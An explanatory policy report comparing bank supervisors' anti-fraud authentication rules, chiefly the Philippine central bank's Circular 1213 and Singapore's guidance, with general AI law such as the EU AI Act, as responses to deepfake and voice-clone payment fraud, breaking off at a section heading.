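# Financial supervisors and AI-enabled fraud: authentication rules compared with general AI law

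## How AI-enabled payment fraud works and who writes the rules

In AI-enabled payment fraud, criminals use artificial intelligence to produce voices, faces, documents or messages that deceive a bank or its customers. A voice clone is artificial speech that imitates a particular person. A deepfake is an image, video or recording that software has generated or altered so that a real person appears to say or do something. A synthetic identity is an invented person built from real and fabricated data, sometimes with an AI-generated face.

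Much of the law that applies to AI-enabled payment fraud is older than the AI tools. Banks have long had to check that a customer is real and has approved a payment. Financial supervisors write and enforce these duties. They license and examine banks and payment firms and can penalise them, and in many countries the supervisor is the central bank. Supervisors write sectoral rules, which bind one industry whatever technology its firms use. General AI law, such as the European Union's AI Act, the best-known example, applies to AI systems across all industries. Some people think supervisors should deal with this fraud, and others would leave it to general AI law. A third group thinks it matters more who must bear the losses, because they expect whoever bears them to find ways to prevent them.

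How convincing each view seems depends on when in an account's life the fraud occurs. AI helps fraudsters open accounts under synthetic identities, take over other people's accounts, and persuade real customers, or employees who control a company's money, to pay. Authentication in the strict sense deals only with account takeover.

### What authentication checks

To authenticate a customer, a bank checks a claim ("I am the holder of this account") against evidence it registered earlier. Each piece of evidence is called an authentication factor, and it can be something the customer knows (such as a password), has (such as a phone) or is (such as a face or fingerprint). A one-time password (OTP) is a short code, usually sent by text message, that works for a single login or payment. It is evidence that the person typing it has the customer's phone, or has at least seen the code sent to it.

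EU law requires at least two independent authentication factors from different categories, a rule known as strong customer authentication. For online payments it adds dynamic linking, which ties the authentication code to one amount and one payee, so that changing either makes the code invalid. This is meant to stop a criminal who intercepts a session from redirecting a payment the customer has approved.

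Biometric matching can happen on the customer's phone or at the bank. A phone can compare a fingerprint with a template stored on the phone and send the bank only the result, so the bank learns only that someone whose finger the phone recognises has unlocked it. With server-side biometrics, the bank holds the template and does the matching. In both arrangements, face matching measures how alike two images are and accepts the pair if the score passes a threshold. It cannot establish that the image came from a person, so liveness detection is used to check that the sample comes from a living person who is present at that moment. Fraudsters try to defeat liveness detection with presentation attacks, which show the camera a fake such as a photo, a mask or a screen, and injection attacks, which bypass the camera and feed fake images into the software. Liveness products differ a good deal in how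 well they resist either type of attack.

### Opening an account

A bank that opens accounts remotely typically asks applicants to photograph an identity document and then their own face, and compares the two. This is not quite authentication, because the bank has no earlier record of the applicant to compare with. The comparison is informative if the document is genuine, but if a fraudster fabricated both pictures, a match shows only that they agree with each other. A liveness check, or a comparison with a record outside the applicant's control, such as a national identity register, could in principle expose the fabrication.

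Crowe's *Deepfakes and the Changing Risk Landscape for Finance Institutions* (2025) cites an Indonesian institution which reported in August 2024 that fraudsters had used AI-generated photos to get through its remote identity check for loan applications. A year later, Singapore's central bank and financial supervisor, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), published a paper on deepfakes. Its suggestions, as summarised in Linklaters' *Singapore MAS sounds the alarm on deepfake dangers for FIs*, include liveness detection that covers deepfakes, protection against injection attacks, and regular tests in which a bank simulates deepfake attacks on its own systems. They also include "cancellable" biometrics, templates that a bank can revoke and replace after a theft, as it would a password.

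Authentication does not help once the account is open, because the fraudster chose the password, holds the phone and enrolled the face, so every login passes the checks. They can then borrow and disappear without repaying, or use the account to receive money stolen from others.

### Taking over an account

Authentication exists to prevent account takeover, in which a criminal gains control of a genuine customer's account. The criminal lacks the customer's authentication factors, so a sound check should stop the login or the payment. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which counts complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, put takeover losses at $359.7 million from about 4,700 complaints, and placed an alert next to that figure about criminals who pose as bank support staff. The total covers all takeovers, with or without AI.

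That alert points to the weakness of factors that a customer can hand over. A customer can give a caller a password or an OTP in a few seconds, and a cloned voice or a fluent, error-free message makes the caller more believable. A cryptographic key that never leaves the phone is much harder to give away, because the customer has nothing to read out. AI can also undermine any check that treats a voice or a face as proof of identity, because a fraudster may be able to fake either one. These are weaknesses in particular factors, which a bank can replace with stronger ones.

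The law usually classes the resulting payment as unauthorised. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, of 2015, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it, and the bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment. In authorised payment fraud, the genuine customer is deceived into approving the payment, and in many countries the customer then bears the loss unless a special scheme shifts it. The two are not always easy to tell apart. A customer who reads a code to a fake bank employee has helped the thief without agreeing to the transfer, and banks and customers argue over whether such carelessness should rule out a refund.

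### Persuading the real customer to pay

A case from Singapore shows why authentication does so little to stop this kind of fraud. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Singapore And Hong Kong Police Force Recover Over $670,000 In A Scam* (2025), someone posing as the chief financial officer of a multinational company contacted its finance director on WhatsApp on 24 March 2025 about a confidential restructuring. A supposed lawyer phoned to stress secrecy, and the director signed a non-disclosure agreement. On 25 March he joined a Zoom call with impostors who used deepfakes to pose as the chief executive and others. The next day he sent over US$499,000 from the company's HSBC account to another company's account in Singapore.

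The fraudsters deceived only the director, who had authority to pay. The police do not describe HSBC's checks on the transfer, but nothing in their account suggests that anyone stole a credential or broke into a system. The director presumably authenticated himself in the ordinary way and correctly passed. Dynamic linking would have made no difference, because he intended to pay that amount to that payee.

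Quick action saved the money. The receiving account was a mule account, which criminals control and use to pass on stolen money, and over US$494,000 had already gone to Hong Kong. On 27 March the fraudsters asked for another US$1.4 million. The director then realised what had happened and alerted HSBC, which notified the police at once. By the following day, the Hong Kong police had withheld everything that had reached accounts there, and the Singapore police had seized the remainder, a little over US$5,000, in the mule account. If the fraudsters had stopped at the first payment, the director might have noticed much later.

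On 12 March, twelve days before the first message, the Singapore Police Force, MAS and the Cyber Security Agency (CSA) had already described almost the same sequence in their *Joint Advisory on Scams Involving Digital Manipulation*: the WhatsApp approach, the Zoom call with false executives, the false lawyer and the non-disclosure agreement. They urged businesses to verify urgent transfer instructions directly, through established channels. A call to the real chief financial officer on a known number would very probably have stopped the fraud. It is unknown whether the company had seen the advisory, which placed no duty on it.

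Fideuram, itself a bank and the private banking arm of Italy's largest lender, Intesa Sanpaolo, lost far more in February 2026. Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) puts the loss at €95 million. Fideuram's chairman at the time received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from Intesa's chief executive, asking for urgent help with an overseas transaction. A call confirming the request then seemed to come from a senior lawyer he knew. He recognised the voice, but it was a clone, according to il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026), which draws on the first report of the case, in Corriere della Sera. Emails made to look like the law firm's then gave details of the foreign accounts. The finance director sent the money on the chairman's instruction, mostly to China and Hong Kong.

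So the transfers went through two people, and the fraudsters needed to deceive only the more senior one. No one had to break into a computer system. Fideuram's internal controls raised the alarm only after the transfers had left. A bank in China then blocked and returned more than €40 million, and prosecutors in Milan, working with Lisbon, found €13 million in a Portuguese bank. About €36 million is missing, some or all of it now in cryptocurrency. These figures do not quite add up (€95 million less €53 million leaves €42 million), and they need some caution because Reuters relies on two unnamed sources, and both Intesa and Fideuram declined to comment.

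AI played a fairly narrow role in the Italian fraud. Anyone can send a WhatsApp message under a false name, and people have forged emails for decades. The cloned voice supplied the confirmation, which undermined the safeguard a careful person would rely on, speaking to someone they know. The Singapore advisory's lesson that what counts is who places the call, and to which number, applies here.

Individuals are exposed too. In May 2026, a businessman in Singapore lost S$4.9 million after a Zoom call with a deepfake of the prime minister, according to press reports collected in the OECD's *Singapore Businessman Scammed via Deepfake Impersonation of Government Officials* (2026). A company can require a second signature or a call back before paying, but an individual's bank may be the only other party in a position to question a payment. Banks can do this by watching for unusual payees and amounts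 or by delaying large transfers. These measures are based on the transaction, not the identity of the person making it.

### How much fraud involves AI

The FBI publishes the most detailed official count. Of the 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, 22,364 carried the label "AI related", about 2.2 per cent. They accounted for $893 million of the $20.877 billion in reported losses, about 4.3 per cent. Investment scams made up $632 million of the AI-related losses. In business email compromise, the category closest to the two company cases above, criminals impersonate executives or suppliers to obtain a transfer. AI-related complaints accounted for only $30 million of the more than $3 billion lost in that category.

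In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, fraud reports in which victims identified AI as a factor rose from 193 in the 2024–25 financial year to 956 in 2025–26, and the associated losses rose from £1.2 million to £9.6 million. These figures come from *City of London Police intelligence assessment highlights emerging fraud trends*, published in September 2026 by Report Fraud, the national fraud-reporting service. Some of the increase may be due to victims becoming more likely to suspect AI.

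Both counts depend on victims noticing AI, so they miss convincing fakes that go undetected. The FBI says that many victims of investment scams do not realise how far AI may be involved. The counts can also include fraud that did not involve AI. The FBI's label covers complaints "reporting AI-related information", which is a looser standard than an investigator establishing that criminals used AI, and some people will mistake a good human impersonator for a deepfake.

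Investigators cannot easily establish afterwards whether a fraud used AI. Singapore's police do not track deepfake cases. In the Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs' *Reports and enforcement actions involving AI-generated deepfake content impersonating public figures* (2026), the home affairs minister told a member of parliament that identifying AI-generated content typically takes detailed forensic work, which many investigations do not need and which may prove inconclusive. Video footage sometimes shows signs of fakery, whereas an unrecorded phone call leaves no such evidence. The Singapore Police Force's *Footage from Zoom video conference involving impersonation of senior government officials* (2026) pointed to a distorted background and a partly obscured Zoom logo in one fraudulent conference.

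Large cases also distort small totals. Fideuram lost about $108 million, more than three times what American businesses reported losing to all AI-related email compromise in 2025, and the public learned of it only seven months later. A handful of similar cases that companies have kept quiet would change the totals considerably. The official shares are best read as counting only the frauds in which somebody recognised AI. The true share is probably higher, but nobody currently knows by how much.

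### What a supervisor can order

A supervisor's power over this fraud starts with licensing, because a firm needs a licence to take deposits or move other people's money. The supervisor can attach conditions to the licence or withdraw it. It also writes binding rules, sends examiners to check compliance, and penalises firms that break the rules. It does not need a criminal conviction to act, and usually does not need a fraud to have occurred. For example, an examiner who finds a weak login procedure can order the bank to fix it.

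Supervisors publish both binding and non-binding documents, and the names of the documents can mislead. Statutes rank highest. A legislature passes them, they can bind anyone within their scope, and they give the supervisor its powers. In Singapore, directions rank next, and these include directives and notices. *Regulatory Instruments Issued by MAS* explains that a directive primarily binds an individual firm and a notice a whole class of firms. MAS can specify whether a breach is a criminal offence. *Regulatory Instruments*, published by Brunei's central bank, BDCB, gives the same ranking for Brunei.

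Codes, guidelines and policy statements issued under the relevant section of Singapore's Payment Services Act 2019, which governs payment firms, are not subsidiary legislation, according to the copy of the Act on the legal site LawPlayer. However, a firm's observance of guidelines can affect how risky the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) judges it to be, as Baker McKenzie's *What are the main sources of regulatory laws in your jurisdiction?* notes, and a breach of a code can bring a private reprimand or public censure without being an offence.

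The word "circular" can confuse readers who compare countries, because a circular gives guidance in Singapore, while the Philippine central bank issues its binding regulations as circulars. A Philippine circular can therefore require every bank in the country to change how its customers log in.

An information paper is weaker than any of these. The deepfake paper that the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) published on 18 September 2025 aims to raise awareness and lists measures that firms could adopt, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes information paper on Cyber Risks Associated with Deepfakes* (2025). The Singapore Ministry of Law's *Cyber Risks Associated with Generative Artificial Intelligence and Deepfakes* passed the paper on to the dealers that the ministry regulates and "encouraged" them to review it and implement what applied to them. The paper is not regulation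 in MAS's own usage, since MAS's *Tenets of Effective Regulation* ties that term in particular to legally enforceable rules made through legislation, regulations, directions and notices. A bank would not break any rule merely by ignoring the paper, though it might face difficult questions after a loss.

Even a supervisor's strongest rules apply only to the firms it supervises. MAS can tell a bank how to verify a new customer, which authentication factors to use and when to hold a transfer. As bank supervisor, it cannot require a manufacturer's finance director to call back before paying, and it does not license WhatsApp or Zoom. Fideuram is unusual because the victim was itself a supervised bank, and supervisors routinely oversee banks' internal controls. For online services, Singapore relies on the Online Criminal Harms Act, under which police who reasonably suspect that content furthers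 a scam can direct a provider to block users' access to it, whether or not anyone used AI to make it.

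## The case for financial supervisors, with the Philippines as the fullest example

People who want financial supervisors to deal with AI-enabled fraud are usually applying a wider argument, that the regulator of each industry should handle the harms AI does there. For banking, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Supervisors already have legal powers over banks, data about payments, and examiners who can inspect a bank's systems.
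2. Their rules cover stolen accounts and false identities whatever tool the criminal used, so a new AI tool does not put a fraud outside the rules.
3. They can amend their rules without waiting for a legislature to pass a statute.
4. They know their industry well enough to choose the right safeguards.
5. Therefore, supervisors should deal with AI-enabled fraud.

The case for financial supervisors depends on their knowing enough to write good rules, though advocates often leave this unstated. A regulator with ample powers and a quick procedure can still write a bad rule. The case also assumes that the alternatives would do worse, but a general AI law might reach people whom no supervisor can.

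The British government took this position in its 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. It proposed no AI statute or AI regulator at first. Existing regulators would apply five common principles, including safety, fairness and accountability, in their own fields, and ministers expected to later add a legal duty to have regard to the principles. In 2016 a panel for Stanford University's *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* had called attempts to regulate AI in general misguided, because AI has no clear definition and its risks differ from field to field. Alex Engler, then at the Brookings Institution, argued for a sector-by-sector system in *A comprehensive and distributed approach to AI regulation* (2023), but he doubted that American agencies had enough power. He wanted Congress to let them subpoena information about algorithms and write rules for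 the most consequential ones in their fields.

Financial supervisors tend to act on the same view without arguing for it. In *Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, for example, Canada's bank supervisor, OSFI, derives its expectations about the most capable AI models from its existing guidelines on third parties, technology and operational resilience.

The Philippines allows a closer test because its central bank, the Bangko Sentral ng Pilipinas (BSP), supervises banks and payment firms, has written unusually detailed fraud rules, and works under a statute that links those rules to refunds.

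### The 2024 Act and its restitution rule

The Philippines' Anti-Financial Account Scamming Act (Congress of the Philippines, *Republic Act No. 12010*, 2024), which President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. signed on 20 July 2024, creates two main crimes. Money muling means using, lending, selling or opening an account to move money that the person knows to be criminal. A social engineering scheme means obtaining someone's passwords, account details or similar information by deception, and so gaining unauthorised control of the account. Social engineering is punishable by ten to twelve years in prison, or life if the criminal uses a service that sends messages to fifty or more people.

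The Act does not mention AI. Its definition of electronic communications covers phone calls, text messages, social-media messages and email, so a criminal who gets a customer's password with a cloned voice commits the same crime as one who uses their own voice. On this point, the Act supports the claim that sectoral rules apply whatever tool is used.

The definition has a gap that does not depend on AI. Social engineering requires the criminal to obtain identifying information and gain control of the account. The criminals who deceived Fideuram, the Italian private bank, did neither, since its own staff sent the money. A similar fraud in the Philippines would probably fall outside the definition because the victim would be making the payment, although the owner of the receiving account could still be guilty of money muling.

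Under Section 6, banks and payment firms must protect access to accounts with adequate risk management systems, such as multi-factor authentication and fraud monitoring, in proportion to their size and complexity. A firm must restore the customer's money if it fails to do this, or if it fails to exercise "the highest degree of diligence" in preventing losses from the Act's offences. The customer does not need to wait for a conviction. But a firm that the BSP determines to be compliant is not liable for such losses.

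The BSP writes the standards, examines the banks and decides whether they comply, and its decision can settle whether a customer gets money back. This gives a bank a stronger reason to follow the BSP's rules than the fear of a fine would. It also gives the bank less reason to do more than the rules require, since compliance already protects it.

The Act does not specify whether a bank must have been compliant on the day of the fraud, or how often the BSP must check. It is also unclear whether a bank with adequate systems is liable when it handles one customer's case carelessly, because the exemption covers any loss from the offences but the restitution rule treats a lack of diligence as a separate ground for liability. The courts will presumably have to decide.

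Newswav's legal-advice column *Tricked by a scammer?* describes one such dispute. A reader wrote that her 62-year-old mother had lost ₱1.3 million, roughly US$20,000, after a call from someone posing as bank staff. The caller read out an OTP and the mother repeated it. The bank denied fault and refused a refund. The column cited Section 6, under which the claim depends on the bank's safeguards and diligence. The section has no exception for careless customers, though the claim would probably fail if the BSP found the bank compliant.

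Other parts of the Act do more for customers who approve a payment themselves. A firm may hold disputed money for up to 30 calendar days, or longer if a court allows it, when it has reasonable grounds to believe that the transaction is unusual, lacks a clear economic purpose, comes from unlawful activity or involved social engineering. Many payments that deceived customers approve would meet at least one of those tests. A firm is not liable for holding money in line with the BSP's rules. If it fails to hold money when the rules require it, it must compensate for the loss. If it holds money improperly or for too long, it faces administrative action.

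The Act also gives the BSP powers over people it does not license. It can investigate accounts that may be involved in these crimes, apply for cybercrime warrants, and share what it finds with law enforcement. Bank secrecy laws do not apply to these investigations or to the process in which banks jointly verify a disputed payment. Only Congress could set those laws aside, and the exemption from liability almost certainly needed a statute too. The BSP can change the technical detail by itself, which supports the case for supervisors, but it depended on Congress for much of the legal force behind that detail.

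### What Circular 1213 requires

The BSP set out the detailed rules in *Circular No. 1213* (2025), dated 30 May 2025, which amends its manuals of regulations for banks, other financial institutions and payment systems. The strictest requirements apply to firms that offer advanced electronic payment services and averaged at least ₱75 million (a little over US$1 million) a month in online transactions over the previous six months. Daily Tribune's *BSP: No more SMS, email OTPs* (2026) reports that the threshold covers most universal and commercial banks, all digital banks, and some thrift, rural and cooperative banks. Smaller firms must still assess their own risks and choose suitable protections.

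Every firm above the threshold must run a fraud management system, meaning software that monitors transactions as they happen and can block them. The system must apply five kinds of rules.

| Rule | What the system monitors | What might trigger it |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction velocity | The number, value and pattern of transactions in a set period | A burst of near-identical transfers, perhaps from a bot |
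| Device and account changes | A new phone, mobile number or email address, and the transactions that follow | A large transfer soon after a change of number |
| Geolocation | Where the person starting the transaction is | A transfer from an unexpected country |
| Blacklist screening | Merchants, devices and internet addresses with a record of fraud or poor security | A payment to a merchant involved in verified fraud |
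| Behavioural anomalies | Departures from the customer's usual habits, and patterns across many transactions | Many transfers to the same few recipients with no business purpose |

These rules cover the transaction as well as the login, so they can catch a payment that the real customer approved. A behavioural rule might have stopped the finance director's transfer in Singapore if his employer had never paid the recipient before. Such rules can also expose mule accounts, which often receive money from people with no connection to the owner.

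The circular does not mention deepfakes. It mentions machine learning only as something banks must use, alongside fixed rules, to detect fraud, and it requires banks to keep recalibrating their systems as fraud changes. Its detailed requirements for banks' tools apply whatever tools the criminal uses. In the Philippines, the outcome rule is the restitution rule in the Act, and most of what the BSP has added is a list of techniques, which limits how much credit the supervisor deserves for regulating outcomes.

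Several of those techniques target account takeover. After stealing a password, a criminal often tries to link the account to their own phone or number. The circular therefore imposes a 24-hour pause on transactions after a change to the customer's mobile number, email address or registered device, which gives the real owner a day to notice. Only a bank with strong authentication may shorten the pause or limit transactions instead of stopping them, and it then bears full responsibility for the risk. Banks must also keep their apps off insecure devices and check that nobody alters a transaction between the customer's screen and the bank's systems. This check has a similar purpose to the EU's dynamic linking, but the circular does not require a transaction-specific code.

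Headlines about the end of the OTP overstate what the BSP did. All the firms it supervises "should limit" authentication that outsiders can intercept or customers can share, such as codes sent by text or email. Firms above the threshold must go further and adopt strong authentication for transactions their customers initiate. Any of four methods will do:

- biometric authentication, with fingerprint, facial and voice recognition as examples
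- behavioural biometrics, which track how a person types or moves a mouse or phone
- passwordless authentication, which can use biometrics, hardware tokens or cryptographic keys
- adaptive authentication, which adds checks when the location, device or behaviour looks unusual

The methods on this list vary in strength. Cryptographic keys hold up well against a persuasive caller, whereas adaptive authentication mainly helps a bank decide when to ask for more evidence, and its strength depends on what the bank then asks for. Sending another text message after an unusual login would add very little protection.

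The BSP requires strong authentication for transactions it considers high-risk. These include enrolling for digital banking, sending money to third parties, paying by card, and changing credentials or registered devices. Customers may still use an OTP to check a balance or pay a recipient they have already registered. Fintech News Philippines reports that institutions will judge risk from the transaction's value, the payee and the customer's behaviour, which leaves them some discretion over which transactions count as high-risk.

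Customers get a kill switch that lets them suspend an account at once, block outgoing payments and prevent changes to account details. They also get a money lock, which keeps part of the balance from being used in online transactions until they unlock it in person at a branch or through strong authentication online. Customers must be able to revoke the access of devices and outside apps, and to set their own transaction limits.

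The money lock is clever because a thief who gets into the account still cannot move the locked money without passing another check. It does less for someone a criminal has persuaded to pay, because that person can unlock the money. If unlocking requires a branch visit, an employee can at least ask what the payment is for. That safeguard is probably missing when the victim can unlock the money by phone while listening to a convincing voice on another line.

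Two further requirements are relevant to authorised payments. Banks must offer some way to check who the recipient of a transfer is, and their alerts must name the recipient, the amount and the device. Banks must also keep transaction logs for at least five years, including the method of authentication and details of the device. The case for supervisors depends on their having good data, and the BSP has ordered banks to create it by keeping these logs.

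By contrast, the circular devotes one sentence to account opening. It requires banks to have "sound controls and processes" against unauthorised digital onboarding but does not specify what those are. In August, Liang (2026) reported in *Philippines pushes national ID as foundation for financial identity verification* that the BSP had since proposed mandatory authentication through PhilSys, the national identity system. That would give banks an independent record for checking new applicants.

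### The deadline and what banks did next

Firms had one year to comply from the circular's effective date, which was fifteen days after its publication in a newspaper. The deadline was 25 June 2026, the date given in the BSP's press release and reported that day in Newsbytes.PH's *BSP deadline for stronger digital banking authentication takes effect* (2026). This implies that the circular appeared in a newspaper around 10 June 2025. Commsrisk's *Philippines to Phase Out SMS OTPs for Bank Transactions* and Biometric Update's *Philippines moves toward stronger biometric security as OTP risks mount* both gave 30 June 2026. The confusion may have started because some officials and journalists spoke only of a "June 2026" deadline.

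Several banks had asked for more time, according to BusinessWorld's *BSP wants banks to use server-side biometrics to combat financial fraud*. BSP deputy governor Elmore Capule ruled out an extension for the time being and said the firms "have to catch up", Daily Tribune reported in *BSP keeps June 2026 deadline for fraud controls* (January 2026).

It is harder to establish whether institutions complied. At the deadline, the BSP reported that many had made the change early. But Newsbytes.PH's *Metrobank rolls out money lock, geolocation checks against digital fraud* (2026) reports that Metrobank, one of the country's largest banks, announced a money lock, geolocation checks and a 24-hour freeze after critical account changes only in August. The circular had required all three by 25 June. Metrobank may have introduced some of them before publicising them, so the announcement does not prove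 a breach, but it suggests that work on these measures continued after the deadline. Gadgets Magazine's *BPI BEEFS UP APP SECURITY AS SCAMS EVOLVE* (2026) describes the Bank of the Philippine Islands likewise promoting stronger security measures in October.

The BSP does not appear to have published a count of compliant firms or announced a penalty for missing the deadline. Its examiners may know exactly which banks are late, but supervisors do much of their work in private, so customers and researchers cannot easily tell whether a supervisor is pressing banks to comply or doing nothing. This matters more in the Philippines than elsewhere because a customer's refund can depend on whether the bank is compliant.

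The BSP has at least continued to revise its methods. *Circular No. 1232* (2026) amends the same section of the banking manual as Circular 1213 did, within about a year and without a new statute. Manila Bulletin's *New BSP rules force banks to check cyber risks more often* (2026) reports that the new circular replaces the BSP's old ratings of banks' information technology with a broader assessment, and requires all supervised firms to assess their own cybersecurity periodically. In October 2026 the BSP adopted a new method for setting how much capital banks must keep against losses from fraud, cyberattacks and operational failures. The method will apply in full from December 2027, according to *BSP revamps capital rules for banks' fraud, cyber risks* (Ta-Asan, 2026).

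### The draft on server-side biometrics

The BSP's clearest response to deepfakes came in a draft released in early March 2026 and concerns server-side biometrics. These are attractive because the check no longer depends on the phone. If a thief replaces the phone, or registers their own fingerprint on a stolen one, the bank can still compare the biometric sample with its own record.

Press reports differed on what the BSP was proposing. Manila Bulletin's *BSP orders banks to ditch OTPs for fingerprints, facial recognition* (2026) described an order in the form of a draft memorandum, while BusinessWorld described a draft circular that would require the technology. The wording BusinessWorld quotes is milder. It treats server-side biometrics as "a strong and acceptable authentication mechanism" for high-risk transactions and critical account changes if the bank manages the risks, and it lets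 banks use equivalent or stronger methods. This reads more like conditional approval than a mandate.

A bank would still have good reason to adopt the method, because the BSP would consider it when deciding whether the bank's systems were adequate, and so whether the bank was liable under the Act. Cigaral, in *BSP to require banks to adopt strong biometrics authentication*, concluded that a bank without a method the BSP considers strong might have to reimburse customers for stolen funds.

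The draft would require banks to encrypt biometric templates, restrict access to them and avoid keeping raw images, because a central store of biometric data would attract criminals. Banks would also need liveness and deepfake detection, since the BSP recognised that spoofing, replayed recordings and deepfakes could fool a system without it. Staff would review flagged cases, and banks would monitor error rates and bias and provide a secure fallback. The BSP also wanted banks to consider customers whose fingerprints have worn down with age.

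This text does not seem to have become final, and it has no public number. Biometric Update still described it as a draft in May 2026. RegAlert, a regulation-tracking service, had no biometrics memorandum in a list of Philippine issuances it held in October. That is weak evidence, because the list also omits the AI governance principles the BSP issued in June. Unless the BSP has finalised the text without anyone reporting it, the only Philippine instrument that requires deepfake detection does not yet bind any bank.

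### The two AI memoranda of 2026

The BSP had planned to write rules specifically about AI. In March 2025 one of its directors, Melchor Plabasan, promised to issue them within the first half of that year to cover risks that existing rules did not (Ta-Asan, 2025, *BSP to issue new rules on unregulated AI risks*). The BSP issued Memorandum M-2026-031 on 24 June 2026, a year after that target and one day before the deadline for replacing OTPs.

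The memorandum covers banks' own use of AI and sets out five principles (sustainability, transparency, accountability, responsibility and security) that banks should build into their policies. Cigaral, in *BSP sets AI governance framework for banks*, reports that it makes boards and senior managers responsible for oversight. It also recommends that banks disclose their use of AI, check it for bias, and defend it against attacks such as data poisoning, the corruption of data a system learns from. That defense would be useful to a bank whose fraud-monitoring software learns from past transactions. Apart from that, the memorandum has little to do with criminals who use AI against customers.

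SunStar's *BSP issues AI guidelines for financial firms* describes the principles as voluntary and nonbinding, but also as the BSP's "minimum supervisory expectations". In practice they probably carry about as much force as Singapore's information paper on deepfakes. DivinaLaw (2026), a Philippine law firm, advises that firms are "recommended" to develop AI policies but "shall" take steps against risk throughout an AI system's life. The binding law is still the BSP's existing rules on information technology, which cover emerging technologies. In effect, the BSP has adopted the position defended in the British white paper.

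Memorandum M-2026-034, of 6 July 2026, covers attacks by outsiders. According to SunStar's *Banks urged to bolster cyber defenses vs AI-driven threats*, the BSP warned that AI could help criminals find weaknesses, automate attacks and exploit flaws faster and on a larger scale. It encouraged banks to keep an up-to-date inventory of their systems, reduce unnecessary exposure to the internet, strengthen controls such as multi-factor authentication, use AI tools for defence, and prepare for incidents. These are also recommendations, though some overlap with binding duties under other rules.

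Neither memorandum applies to the companies that build the AI. Andrew Bailey chairs the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities. In a letter to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors, published on 31 August, he called on authorities to support safe and responsible release of the most capable models (FSB, 2026). A central bank can order a bank to repair its systems before criminals obtain a more capable model, but bank regulation gives it no say over whether the developer releases that model. This is the most serious limit on the argument for supervisors, and better expertise would not remove it.

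### Voice recognition as a test of expertise

Circular 1213 lists voice recognition, along with fingerprint and facial recognition, as an example of biometric authentication, on the ground that biometrics "can be difficult to replicate or steal". This was already wrong for voices when the BSP issued the circular in May 2025. In February 2023, the journalist Joseph Cox had used an AI-generated copy of his voice to get into his own account at Lloyds Bank in Britain. Recordings of people speaking are easy to obtain, and a criminal can use one to generate new sentences in the same voice.

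The mistake has legal consequences. A bank above the ₱75 million threshold could rely on voice recognition for transfers and point out that the method is on the BSP's list. If the BSP accepted this and found the bank compliant, a customer whose voice criminals had cloned might lose the right to restitution. The refund rule, which is meant to make banks careful, could then protect a bank because it used a check that AI has defeated.

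The danger may be small in practice. The circular mentions voice as an example, and the BSP could still judge a bank's system inadequate. A bank that used voice recognition would also need the five kinds of fraud rule, any of which might stop a fraudulent payment. It is unclear how many Philippine banks use voice recognition for payments, and those that do may combine it with other factors.

No later guidance seems to have corrected the example. In its March 2026 draft, the BSP recognised that deepfakes can fool biometric systems and called for detection, which would help with voices if the requirement covers them. But press accounts of the draft discuss fingerprints and faces, and do not mention any change to the list in Circular 1213. The stated purpose of Circular 1232 was to change how the BSP assesses banks. In its June memorandum on AI, the BSP states that it "does not endorse or prohibit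 specific technologies or tools", which is hard to reconcile with a binding circular that gives voice recognition as an example of a strong method. M-2026-034 recommends multi-factor authentication in general terms.

Outside specialists may not have noticed either. Commsrisk, which covers fraud over communications networks, reproduced the list, including voice recognition, and found "a lot of common sense" in the BSP's requirements.

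The BSP could have quickly removed voice recognition with a short circular, and it amended the same section of its manual for another purpose within about a year. The argument for supervisors overlooks that the power to amend rules keeps them current only if someone notices when a rule is out of date. The BSP apparently learned about deepfakes in time to include them in a new draft, but it did not revisit the rule already in force.

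## The case for general AI law

A central bank can strike voice recognition off its list of strong authentication methods, but it cannot stop a software company from cloning voices without the speakers' permission. Supporters of general AI law start from that limit. Their argument does not depend on supervisors being slow or ill-informed. Even excellent bank rules take effect only at the bank, after someone has made the fake and often after the victim has believed it. In steps:

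1. A convincing voice clone or deepfake comes from a tool that somebody built and somebody hosts.
2. Bank rules bind neither the builder nor the host.
3. Bank rules also do little for victims whose money leaves by some other route, or for the people whose faces and voices criminals copy.
4. Telecoms companies, insurers and letting agents also check identities remotely. Without a common law, each industry must work out its own defence against the same fakes.
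5. A duty on toolmakers would protect all of these people at once.
6. Therefore, the law should tackle fraud where the fake is made as well as at the bank.

The conclusion is modest. It is compatible with everything in the case for supervisors except the claim that sectoral rules are enough.

The fifth step is the weakest. It assumes that criminals use tools whose makers obey the law, or at least that losing those tools would hinder them. Michael Barr, a governor of the US central bank, made a version of the second point in a speech (Federal Reserve, 2025). He wanted deepfake attacks to succeed less often and to require more resources. Bank controls mostly lower the chance of success, while a law on AI tools could increase the resources an attack requires. Higher costs would probably discourage a gang that makes hundreds of calls a day for small sums, but would hardly matter to criminals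 seeking €95 million from an Italian private bank.

### Who carries which duty under the EU's AI Act

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act in July. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the resulting text.

Most duties fall on either a provider or a deployer. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. A company that sells voice cloning by subscription is a provider, and a criminal who subscribes will usually be a deployer.

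| Provision | Who carries the duty | What it does | Effect on a criminal user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 5(1)(a) | Providers and deployers | Bans AI systems that use deceptive techniques to push people into harmful decisions | Applies, but fraud is already a crime |
| Article 50(1) | Providers | Requires chatbots and AI callers to make clear that they are AI | None directly |
| Article 50(2) | Providers | Requires a machine-readable mark in AI-generated output | None directly, though the criminal's output may carry the mark |
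| Article 50(4) | Deployers | Requires a label that people can see or hear on deepfakes | Applies on paper |
| Articles 53 and 55 | Providers of general-purpose models | Require documentation and, for the most capable models, work to reduce serious risks | None directly |
| Annex III, points 1(a) and 5(b) | Nobody | Keep identity verification and financial-fraud detection out of two high-risk categories | None |

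### Marking AI-generated output

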